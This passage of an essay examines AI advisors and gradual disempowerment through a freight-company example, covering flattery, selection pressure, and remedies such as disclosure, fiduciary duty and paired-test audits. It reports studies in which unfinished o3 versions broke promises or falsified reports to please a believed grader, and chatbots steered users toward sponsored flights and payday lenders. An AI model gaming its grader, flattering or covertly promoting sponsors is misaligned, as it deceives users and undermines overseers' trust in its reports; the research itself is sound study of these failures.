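| Every set the person could come to have, all of which must prefer the result to inaction | The AI may again be able to do almost nothing |

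The head of the freight company might at first want people to choose her drivers. After a year with an advisor that makes more and more of her decisions, she might prefer to leave hiring to AI. The advisor was aligned with her later preferences but not her earlier ones. Her earlier preferences are not a safe standard either, because she may have changed her mind after seeing good results, in which case an advisor that held her to her old opinion would be obstructing her.

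*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) makes the stronger claim that AI systems trying to fulfil people's preferences will converge on changing what people intend, even if the systems don't seek power. It argues that developers should therefore evaluate effects on human agency separately. The results of Carroll and colleagues support only a weaker version, in which a system's reason to change someone's preferences depends on which preferences its developers use to score it, how far ahead it plans and what it must give up to make the change. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing preferences.

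### A sincere optimist and a flatterer

Even if her aims are clear and stable, someone still has to judge whether the advisor is trying to serve them. An advisor that sincerely overrates AI has a strong claim to be intent-aligned. It recommends the hiring system because it expects the results she wants, lower costs without more accidents. Its error is like mistakenly buying apples for someone who prefers oranges. The Canadian financial advisors who held the same expensive funds as their clients made a similar mistake.

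The case against calling the advisor intent-aligned is that trying to help includes trying to find out whether its advice is right. An assistant who has seen ten forecasts fail and makes the eleventh just as confidently is making little effort to do that. One participant in the discussions of Christiano's definition also asked where to draw the line between being wrong about what a user wants and pursuing something else. If all the advisor's errors favour automation, an observer could equally describe it as pursuing automation competently.

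How the advisor responds to evidence can help decide between these descriptions. Suppose it has forecast that automatic hiring will save $220,000 a year, and then sees records showing that the system picked several dangerous drivers. If it cuts the forecast and changes its recommendation, it was simply mistaken. If it keeps recommending the system but changes its reason, first to competitors buying it and then to a shortage of staff, it is probably pursuing automation. A failure to learn is harder to interpret. In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts after failed contracts, which may reflect limited ability more than a lack of effort.

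The flattering advisor is aligned with her present request if she asks for encouragement before a difficult board meeting. The claim that it is aligned is much weaker if she asks whether the hiring system is safe, because her aims then require a franker answer. Ignorance doesn't excuse the advisor, since it would have given that answer to someone who expressed no opinion.

The best argument that the advisor is intent-aligned is that it may not be trying to please her. Christiano warned against assuming that a system's motive is whatever its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people are not generally trying to have as many descendants as possible. Training on human approval might likewise produce a model that seeks approval, or one that tries to help but has a habit of agreeing. Only the second could count as intent-aligned, though with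 a defect, but both would tell her that the trial was convincing.

### Testing what a model is trying to do

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether models try to please their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model that serves the grader behaves exactly like one that serves people. The researchers found a way to tell these two motives apart by changing what the models believed about the grader.

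Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then received a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise. The models were unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

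| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader rewarded. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to succeed.

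Højmark and colleagues had good reason to make the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's. A model that learns only that the grader likes something may infer that users like it too, and do it for their sake. The researchers also had a reason to convey the preferences through training documents instead of the prompt. When the prompt stated the preferences, models sometimes recognised it as a test, and one sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

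In other tests, the grader and users preferred different programming styles, and the differences were harmless. On average, later versions of o3 favoured the grader's preference more strongly than early ones did. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tests. On one point of style, the gap in the grader's favour was 83 points for this version and 29 for the ordinary model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary for OpenAI's blog, describes a more blatant case, in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. The model noticed stray data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

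Højmark and colleagues conclude that a model that knowingly pleases its grader against its developers' wishes should not be considered aligned. The late version of o3 fits that description in these tests. But the finding that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The extra training may also have changed more than the models' beliefs. Since these versions of o3 had no safety training, the results don't show that any advisor on the market behaves this way.

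Researchers could use the method on the flattering advisor. They would teach one copy that the people who rate advice reward agreement while company heads want frank criticism, and teach another copy the reverse. Both copies would then assess the same flawed plan to automate hiring. Suppose the first copy endorses the plan in 80% of runs and the second in 30%. The advisor is then agreeing to please the raters. If the second copy endorses it more often, the advisor is following what it believes company heads want. If both endorse it in 55% of runs, agreeing is more likely a habit that doesn't depend on either belief.

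### Serving the maker and surviving in the market

Christiano's definition concerns an AI and a particular operator, so an advisor can be aligned with its maker and misaligned with the head of the freight company. If it recommends automatic hiring because its maker sells the system, it isn't trying to do what she wants. The best argument in its defense is that she may have agreed to this by choosing a free advisor that she knew promotes its maker's products, as people knowingly take advice from a shop assistant. Her consent means nobody has deceived her, but it doesn't make the advisor try to serve her aims.

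An advisor's answers show whether it serves her or its maker only on questions where their interests diverge. Both gain from automatic pricing, so the advisor would recommend it either way.

An advisor may instead favour aggressive competition because bolder advisors have survived in the market, without knowing that this is why it exists. Suppose 1,000 advisors each sincerely estimate what the freight company would gain by matching its rival's trial. The company would in fact lose $10,000. The estimates follow a bell curve centred on that figure, with a standard deviation of $20,000, so the advisors are right on average. But customers prefer bold advice, and only the 10% with the highest estimates stay in business. The top tenth of a bell curve lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the middle, so the survivors expect an average gain of

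−$10,000 + 1.755 × $20,000 ≈ $25,000.

Even the least optimistic advisor still on the market expects a gain of about $15,600 from matching the rival, so they all recommend it, though none has changed its estimate or tried to attract customers.

Christiano's point about evolution supports calling these surviving advisors intent-aligned, because how an advisor acquired a tendency doesn't determine what it is trying to do. They differ from the systems that Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes, which try to get selected. A fitness-seeking advisor would recommend matching the rival because bold advisors keep their customers, and it would turn cautious as soon as customers wanted caution. A sincere advisor would keep giving the same advice after that change, and customers would replace it with one that was already sincerely cautious.

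The case against calling the surviving advisors aligned is that the head of the freight company gets whichever sincere advisor sells, from a market that isn't designed to serve her goals. The model itself can be intent-aligned even though the process that supplies it is not, and on this argument she is no better off than if the model were serving its maker.

### An advisor that warns and then helps

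The remaining advisor doesn't distort its advice. It tells the head of the freight company that the trial was too small to reveal rare accidents, that the company may be unable to take hiring back once it is automated, and that waiting could cost her some contracts. She replies that she can't let her rival get ahead, and the advisor agrees to help her automate hiring and cut the trial to three months, as she asks.

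The advisor has done what its user asked after making sure that she understood the risks to her aims. Refusing would have put its judgment in place of hers. Handing decisions to AI is also sometimes the right choice, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues.

One argument against calling this advisor aligned is that the person it advises chose under pressure. On reflection, she might prefer that neither company shortened its trial. An advisor trying to serve that wish would suggest an industry-wide minimum trial period before helping her shorten hers. The people most at risk from a hasty trial include other road users, and an advisor can be perfectly aligned with her while ignoring them.

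It is also hard to define a fair explanation. The participant who worried about AI making people wiser by design argued that people's preferences are unsettled whenever an option has both good and bad consequences. An AI can change what they prefer by making one consequence more vivid. Giving the overall odds would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The same participant disagreed that an AI must have been misaligned if its principal ends up unhappy or dead. Someone may strongly prefer not to upset the status quo or question a cherished belief. An AI that respects this is following the person's preferences, even if the result is terrible.

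So this advisor is aligned with her request and with her aims as she understands them. It is aligned with her wishes on reflection only if she would still stand by her choice. This case is harder for the optimistic argument than the other four because she may lose control even though the advice is sound.

### The offer of a riskier successor

In the LessWrong discussion, the participant who had argued that stopping for advice would be too slow posed a similar hypothetical to Greenblatt. An intent-aligned AI that can build its own successor tells its principal that the successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned, but that an aligned successor will make the principal win. The AI asks whether the principal wants this, and the principal says yes.

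This case involves no deception. Christiano's definition allows an aligned AI to build an unaligned one by mistake, and this AI even states the risk first. Accepting may also be sensible, since a principal with a 50% chance of surviving the competition without the successor would do better to take the 90% chance.

The danger grows if the offer is repeated. Suppose each successor has a 90% chance of being aligned, and one failure is enough to lose control for good. After n successors,

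chance of still being in control = 0.9ⁿ.

If each successor independently has a 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all of them are aligned is 53% after six successors and 48% after seven. Rivals also add to the danger. If two principals each accept one offer, the chance that at least one successor is misaligned is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

Greenblatt's argument assumed that people who learn an arrangement would disempower them will choose a different one. These principals learn only that the arrangement might disempower them, and they think refusing it would be worse.

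### Two teams and the cost of staying in charge

The same participant proposed a simple model of why principals would keep saying yes. Two teams of people and AIs, A and B, compete for a week, and only the more powerful team survives. The people in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible. The people in B ask the same for B, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. The participant predicted that A would survive but its people would no longer be in power.

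If the teams are otherwise equal, B can't do better than A, because adding a condition to a goal never makes it easier to reach. But the model doesn't show how large A's advantage would be, and it makes even a tiny advantage decisive.

Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive, and changed the model in two ways. B's AI would try to give B's people as much power as possible on average, without having to guarantee that they stay in charge. B would start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every position in between equally likely. If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power in all the ways A's can. It only has to leave decisions about the long-run use of resources to people and spend a tiny share of those resources keeping them alive. B would then win almost half the time, even if only one team could survive.

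If alignment isn't solved, B has to spend time working on it. Greenblatt supposed that a month's delay might give B a 50% chance of success. The delay shifts B's starting position to somewhere between four months behind and two months ahead. B is ahead in two of those six months, so

chance that B's people win = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

That is a third of the original 50%. But Greenblatt didn't regard this as gradual disempowerment. He blamed B's failure to align its AI, together with a rival that didn't care whether people stayed in charge.

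He thought they fundamentally disagreed about whether safety requires a one-time sacrifice or a continuing one. He expected a one-time sacrifice to achieve a good deal, partly because it might produce AIs that try to keep people in power and to align themselves better. The other participant expected the sacrifice to continue even after alignment was solved, because checking that a system was aligned would still take a lot of resources. This participant thought it would be irresponsible to trust even a perfectly aligned system without that check, but that people willing to do so would win.

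On Greenblatt's figures, if B loses d months in total, up to three, its chance of being ahead is (3 − d)/6, which is 2/6 after one month, 1/6 after two and zero after three. If B spends a month checking each new generation of AI while A spends nothing, B has no chance of being ahead by the third generation, even if every system it checks turns out to be aligned. If B needs only one month in total, its chance stays at 2/6 however many generations follow.

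Neither of them offered data on what checking would cost. The freight company faces the same question on a smaller scale. If the vendor replaces the model behind its hiring system every six months, a careful trial of the first version is weak evidence about the third, and the company must keep paying for trials that its rival may skip.

Another participant doubted that keeping people involved would be cheap. For $10,000 a month, one company might employ a person and five AI workers, while another employs ten AI workers and attracts the investors. Greenblatt accepted that people might all lose their jobs quickly. He argued only that some people could keep control, and he didn't think the typical person should find this reassuring. The head of the freight company can likewise stay in charge even if no person chooses drivers or quotes prices, as long as she can still decide what happens to the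 profits and change the systems that earn them.

### What "solved alignment" would have to include

Greenblatt's reply is strongest if alignment is solved, so it matters what counts as solving it. One participant in the discussion thought gradual disempowerment could happen without misalignment if "aligned" means roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, but not if it means that the AI does what humanity would want on reflection, or that AI safety is solved altogether.

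On a loose definition, an advisor is aligned if it is trying to help its principal with her requests and aims. A sincerely optimistic advisor meets this definition, as does one that survived because the market favors bold advice, and one that warns its principal and then helps her. A flatterer also meets it if agreeing is only a habit. Developers could then solve alignment in this sense while principals still received distorted advice. The optimistic argument would fail at the step that assumes aligned advisors give useful answers.

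A strict definition could also require an advisor to be accurate about AI and competition, to raise risks that nobody asked about, and to serve what its principal would want on reflection. Such an advisor probably would protect her. But anyone who says "if alignment is solved" in this sense assumes that developers have already overcome overconfidence, pro-AI bias and selection by customers. They are then assuming that the advice is sound, when they were supposed to show that this follows from alignment.

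Greenblatt partly avoids this dilemma by assuming that the advisors are very capable as well as aligned. Greater capability could correct sincere mistakes, and newer Claude models seem less overconfident about finished work than older ones. It would help less with selection, because customers who can't judge advice may still pick the boldest of several capable advisors. Supporters of the argument could keep the loose definition of alignment and add three separate premises: that an advisor forecasts the effects of delegation and racing well, that it mentions the loss of control when a principal asks about one small handover, and that it keeps its customers after doing so. Researchers could test each premise without first agreeing on what alignment means.

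## Remedies: disclosure, duties and independent advice

People can try to improve advice without first settling what alignment means, but a remedy has to fit the cause of the distortion. A rule against conflicts of interest won't correct an AI advisor's sincere mistake, just as it won't correct a human consultant's. If an advisor sincerely overrates AI, someone has to retrain it, correct for its error or consult a source that doesn't make the same error.

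### Telling the client about a conflict of interest

Regulators often respond to conflicts of interest by making advisors disclose them, so that clients can discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can leave clients worse off. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in detail.

In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisors or clients. Clients estimated the value of the coins in six jars. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate. Advisors could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisors earned more when the client's estimate was accurate, and the others when it was too high. Some clients of this second group learned of the advisor's incentive from a note in large print below the advice.

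| Average | Advisor paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus advisor's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Conflicted advisors made suggestions $4.00 higher when the client knew about the conflict. Clients became warier, but the gap between the suggestion and their own estimate widened by only about $2.50. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisors may exaggerate more both to offset the discount they expect and because they feel less guilty about misleading a client who has been warned.

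The jars were hard to judge, and even advisors without a conflict tended to underestimate them, so inflated advice sometimes moved a client closer to the truth. A second experiment used house prices, which people could estimate better. The four houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisors without a conflict suggested $204,000, while conflicted advisors suggested about $236,000 when they didn't disclose the conflict and $255,000 when they did.

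None of these advisors could avoid the conflict, but an AI provider often can, for example by refusing commissions. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested both situations. Advisors knew how many filled dots a large grid contained, and clients had to estimate the number after seeing only a small part of the grid. When advisors couldn't avoid the conflict, disclosure raised their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92.

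In another experiment, advisors could choose between a reward for an accurate estimate and a larger one for an estimate that was far too high. Disclosure reduced the share who chose the larger reward, which put them in conflict with the client, from 63% to 33%. Average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of clients who estimated accurately rose from 14% to 35%. Disclosure can therefore work by leading advisors to avoid conflicts of interest, even if clients use the information badly.

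Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when advisors had a reputation to protect or clients could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made deliberate lies unrealistically easy to spot. They argue that in practice conflicted advisors often believe their own advice, and clients can't tell whether a bad result came from biased advice or bad luck. The head of the freight company would have the same difficulty if the hiring system disappointed her.

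Clients may also respond to a disclosure in unhelpful ways. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) found that disclosure can lower trust in the advice and still increase the pressure to follow it, because clients feel obliged to satisfy the advisor's interests. This pressure is weaker when clients can ignore the advice in private, so it should matter less with a chatbot. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli) found that people discount advice more if the advisor adds that the law requires the disclosure. Otherwise they may take the disclosure as a sign of honesty.

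### Disclosure by chatbots

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a label identifying the chatbot as AI, which nearly everyone already knew. It rose by only 6.3 points when people could also read the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and hide that aim. The chatbot had no information about what people had read, so it couldn't argue harder to compensate, as the human advisors may have done.

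A label had less effect on shoppers' choices. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote those books. When the chatbot came with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, the share was 55.5%, a difference from 61.2% that could be due to chance.

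The studies' results may differ because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, while the label in the other experiment mainly identified the sponsored books. The shoppers also had little reason to resist, because sponsored books were no worse than the others on average. For the freight company, a quotation such as "recommend our hiring system where possible" would probably help more than a label. But if the preference came from training, there would be no instruction to quote.

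### Banning commissions

Britain went further than disclosure with its Retail Distribution Review, which banned financial advisors from taking commission from the companies whose retail investments they recommended and required them to agree their fees with clients. Most of the rules took effect at the end of 2012, according to the country's financial regulator, the FCA (2020).

The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) found that companies whose products had paid little or no commission could now compete more equally. Investment Executive, reporting on the same review, wrote that the commission ban had reduced bias in which products advisors sold. But advisors' charges had probably gone up for at least some clients.

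Critics of such bans worry that people with small savings will lose access to advice. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA concedes RDR has led clients to question value of advice*, the regulator found "little evidence" of a significant fall in availability, though some clients decided that advice wasn't worth paying for once they saw what it cost. Jones (2020), in *Progress in adviser market moving at a 'glacial pace' following FCA reviews*, reports that about 8% of adults had received advice, up from 6% in 2017.

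These totals could hide a loss among smaller clients if richer people were taking more advice. A £1,000 fee is 0.5% of £200,000 but 10% of £10,000. In 2020 the regulator found that advisors' services and prices were similar enough to affect how many people sought advice, King reports in *FCA warns of 'significant price clustering'*. The rise since 2017 is also weak evidence about the years just after the ban.

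A similar rule for AI would stop a hiring vendor from paying the freight company's advisor for a recommendation. It wouldn't cover a provider that recommends its own hiring system, because it pays no commission, and it wouldn't stop a provider from earning more when clients use its advisor more. The owner of the three-truck firm might also have to pay for advice that advertising now funds.

### A duty to put the client first

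A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in the client's best interest. In the United States, only some states impose this duty on stockbrokers. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, compared brokers' sales of annuities, a retirement product, on either side of borders between states with and without the duty. To account for other differences between the states, they used a comparison group of advisors who have the duty everywhere under federal law.

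Brokers with the duty sold annuities whose risk-adjusted returns were 0.25 percentage points higher. Places where the duty applied also had 16% fewer brokerage firms. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that most of this decline came from higher fixed costs, and that firms facing only a higher cost of giving bad advice would usually have improved their advice instead of leaving.

A federal rule that would have extended the duty became final in 2016, but an appeals court struck it down in 2018. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* describes a study in which sales of expensive annuities fell by 43% more than sales of cheaper ones, and investors' average expenses fell by 10%.

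Fiduciary duties can help even when advisors sincerely believe in expensive products, as the Canadian ones seemed to. Besides loyalty, fiduciaries owe their clients a duty of care, which requires them to make an effort on the client's behalf. The threat of a lawsuit gives a firm a reason to check whether its advisors' beliefs are true. This threat is weaker if the client can't show that the advice was bad, as with advice on hiring drivers.

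*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes a fiduciary standard for chatbots. A chatbot would have to disclose any conflict of interest, and if the conflict was serious enough, the provider would have to remove it or have the chatbot decline to answer. For example, a chatbot funded by payday lenders would have to disclose this to someone asking about a small-business loan. Erickson accepts that a fiduciary can make honest mistakes, so an advisor that sincerely overrated AI might not breach the duty.

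Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the duty on developers, because they control the advisor's training and can change it at any time. In Lange's view, a developer can have a conflict of loyalty if it trains a model on engagement or user satisfaction, and can breach its duty even if no user is harmed. Such a duty could apply to training that rewards flattery, which a ban on commissions would not cover. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also supports looking beyond self-interest, arguing that AI agents can fail to serve a user's interests without pursuing any of their own.

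Loyalty becomes harder to define if the freight company and its rival use the same advisor. A human consultant could decline to work for both, but a provider with millions of clients will inevitably serve companies that compete with each other. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. That disclosure had no effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest lawmakers could borrow from the EU regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsors but does not cover chatbots.

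Wu and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces advertising rules, considers it deceptive to present a ranking as objective if companies have paid for their places. The commission also objects to unfair price comparisons and hidden fees.

Erickson writes that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. The disclosure and advertising rules could help the head of the freight company if her advisor concealed a sponsor, but they don't forbid an honest forecast that overestimates what the hiring system will save.

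### Retraining the advisor

Rewarding accurate forecasts of success and penalizing agreement, as Shapira and colleagues do, both require knowing the right answer, which is rarely possible in delegation decisions. Naveed and Fain's instruction to put accuracy before agreement can be used without a known answer, but users liked the version with this instruction less.

A developer could instead reward consistency, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. During training, the advisor would receive the same figures from a principal who hopes to automate hiring and from one who hopes not to, and would lose reward if its recommendations differed. The developer could apply the same penalty if the advisor's recommendation changed when a service was labelled as a team of analysts instead of an AI system.

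This might reduce flattery and the effect of the AI label. But the method shares the limits of paired tests. It can't correct a preference for automation that appears in both versions, and it could teach the advisor to disregard doubts that come from real experience.

### Auditing with paired tests

An outside auditor can run similar comparisons on a finished advisor and find differences that a user who sees only one conversation could not notice. For example, Wu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro recommended the more expensive sponsored flight to 74% of well-off users and 27% of poorer ones.

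Small distortions take many runs to detect. If an advisor recommends a system about half the time, and the auditor runs each version of the question n times, then

standard error of the gap ≈ √(0.5/n).

With 100 runs of each version, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the auditor would usually miss a 5-point distortion. With 1,600 runs of each, it is about 1.8 points, and the auditor would detect the distortion about four times in five.

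The format of a question can also affect the answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models the same moral dilemmas but varied how the story was told and how the models had to answer. Minor changes to the text had relatively little effect, changing the point of view had much more, and changing the answer format reversed the most judgments. An auditor who always asked for a verdict first could therefore miss a bias that appears when the advisor explains its reasoning first.

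The head of the freight company can run a small audit herself, modeled on a test in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026). In that test, six models recommended cars in response to real requests. In a fresh conversation, each model then compared its own choice with a car suggested by an online community, without being told which was which. It could also answer that the cars were equal, that neither was suitable or that it lacked information. She can ask her advisor to recommend a vendor, then have it compare that vendor with another in a fresh conversation, without saying which one it recommended. If it now prefers the other vendor, she has reason to doubt its first answer. If it prefers the same vendor again, its advice is consistent but could still be wrong.

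### Asking for a comparison table

Users can sometimes remove a distortion by changing their message. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' flight experiment with ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They then added each of four short requests to the user's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight.

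| Request added by the user | Open models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The user's request for a table worked better than a change to the company's own instructions. The rate fell from 45% to 26% when the company told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, and to zero when the user asked for a table. But like the prompts that reduced escalation in military simulations, the request helps only if someone knows to add it.

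Much of the effect may come from telling the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, since in the open models that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. The head of the freight company has no equally simple rule for choosing between her safety manager and a hiring system. Her advisor would also have to fill the table with its own forecasts of savings and accidents. A table won't correct forecasts that are too optimistic, and it may make them look more reliable. She could ask for the source of each figure and supply the costs she already knows.

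Maier and colleagues also repeated the test in which a user was in financial trouble. The OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 runs, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers did not try the four requests in this test. They argue that someone in distress is in no position to compare offers, and that only safety training by developers would help.

### Who provides and pays for independent advice

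If governments adopted Greenblatt's 2025 proposal to require AI developers to let outside firms fine-tune their models, one of these firms could sell the freight company a version trained to serve the company. This would reduce the developer's influence over the advice. But the firm would start with the developer's model, so a preference for AI learned from the original training text could remain unless the firm found it and trained it out.

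The outside firm would also need income. If it charged by use or sold hiring systems, it would have the same conflicts as the developer. A flat fee would avoid these conflicts, but a small company might not be able to afford careful testing. If testing advisors on freight decisions cost $50,000, the 100 members of a trade association could split the cost at $500 each. An insurer could also pay, but it would pay for accidents without sharing in the savings, so it might prefer an overly cautious advisor.

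Governments could pay for independent advice for people who can't afford it. One participant in the online discussion of Greenblatt's proposal doubted that the advice would stay independent, because a government could require the advisors to put loyalty to its laws first, and could then rewrite those laws.

An advisor with no financial ties can still make the same mistakes as the one it is checking. Take two advisors that are each wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the second is right in 70% of the cases where the first is wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, then

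chance that both are wrong = 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.26,

and the second is right in only about 14% of the cases where the first is wrong.

Models seem to share some of the relevant errors, as Kaddour and colleagues found for forecasts of success. A competitor's model is therefore a better check on an AI advisor's bias toward its maker than on excessive optimism about AI.

Sah and Loewenstein note that clients rarely seek a second opinion from another human advisor because it takes time and money and may offend the first advisor. Consulting a second chatbot avoids most of these problems, but the head of the freight company would learn more from a source with different information. Her safety manager knows the drivers, though the manager also has a job to protect. She could also ask companies that automated hiring several years ago how it turned out, and check an insurer's claims records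 to see whether their accidents increased.

### Applying the remedies to the freight company

One remaining distortion can be enough to cause a bad decision. Consider again the hiring system that would save $200,000 a year but costs $210,000. If loyalty to the maker, flattery and a preference for AI each inflate the forecast by 10%, the advisor predicts savings of

$200,000 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ $266,000.

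Removing the maker's influence lowers the forecast to $242,000, and then removing the flattery lowers it to $220,000. She would still buy the system and lose money. If an audit had measured the remaining bias, she could divide the forecast by 1.1 and see that the system wasn't worth its price.

| Remedy | How it could help her | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | She learns that the advisor's maker sells the hiring system | Flattery, overconfidence and a sincere preference for AI |
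| Ban on commissions | Vendors can't pay for a recommendation | The provider's income from its own systems and from heavier use |
| Fiduciary duty | The provider risks a lawsuit if it puts its sales first | Honest errors that she can't prove were careless |
| Consistency training | Her enthusiasm no longer changes the recommendation | A preference for automation that appears whatever she says |
| Paired-test audit | She learns how much an AI label changes the forecast | Errors that are the same in both versions |
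| Comparison table | She can compare vendors' prices directly | Inflated forecasts of savings |
| Advisor adapted by an outside firm | The developer has less control over the advice | Biases in the original model and the outside firm's own interests |
| Second model | She may notice favouritism toward one maker | Errors that both models share |

These remedies would also leave her in a race with her rival, because even sound advice to each company can speed up the race. A provider advising both companies might be able to tell that both would accept a minimum trial period. But the duty of confidentiality that Erickson proposes would bar it from revealing either company's position to the other without permission, so its advisor would have to suggest that she propose the trial period herself.
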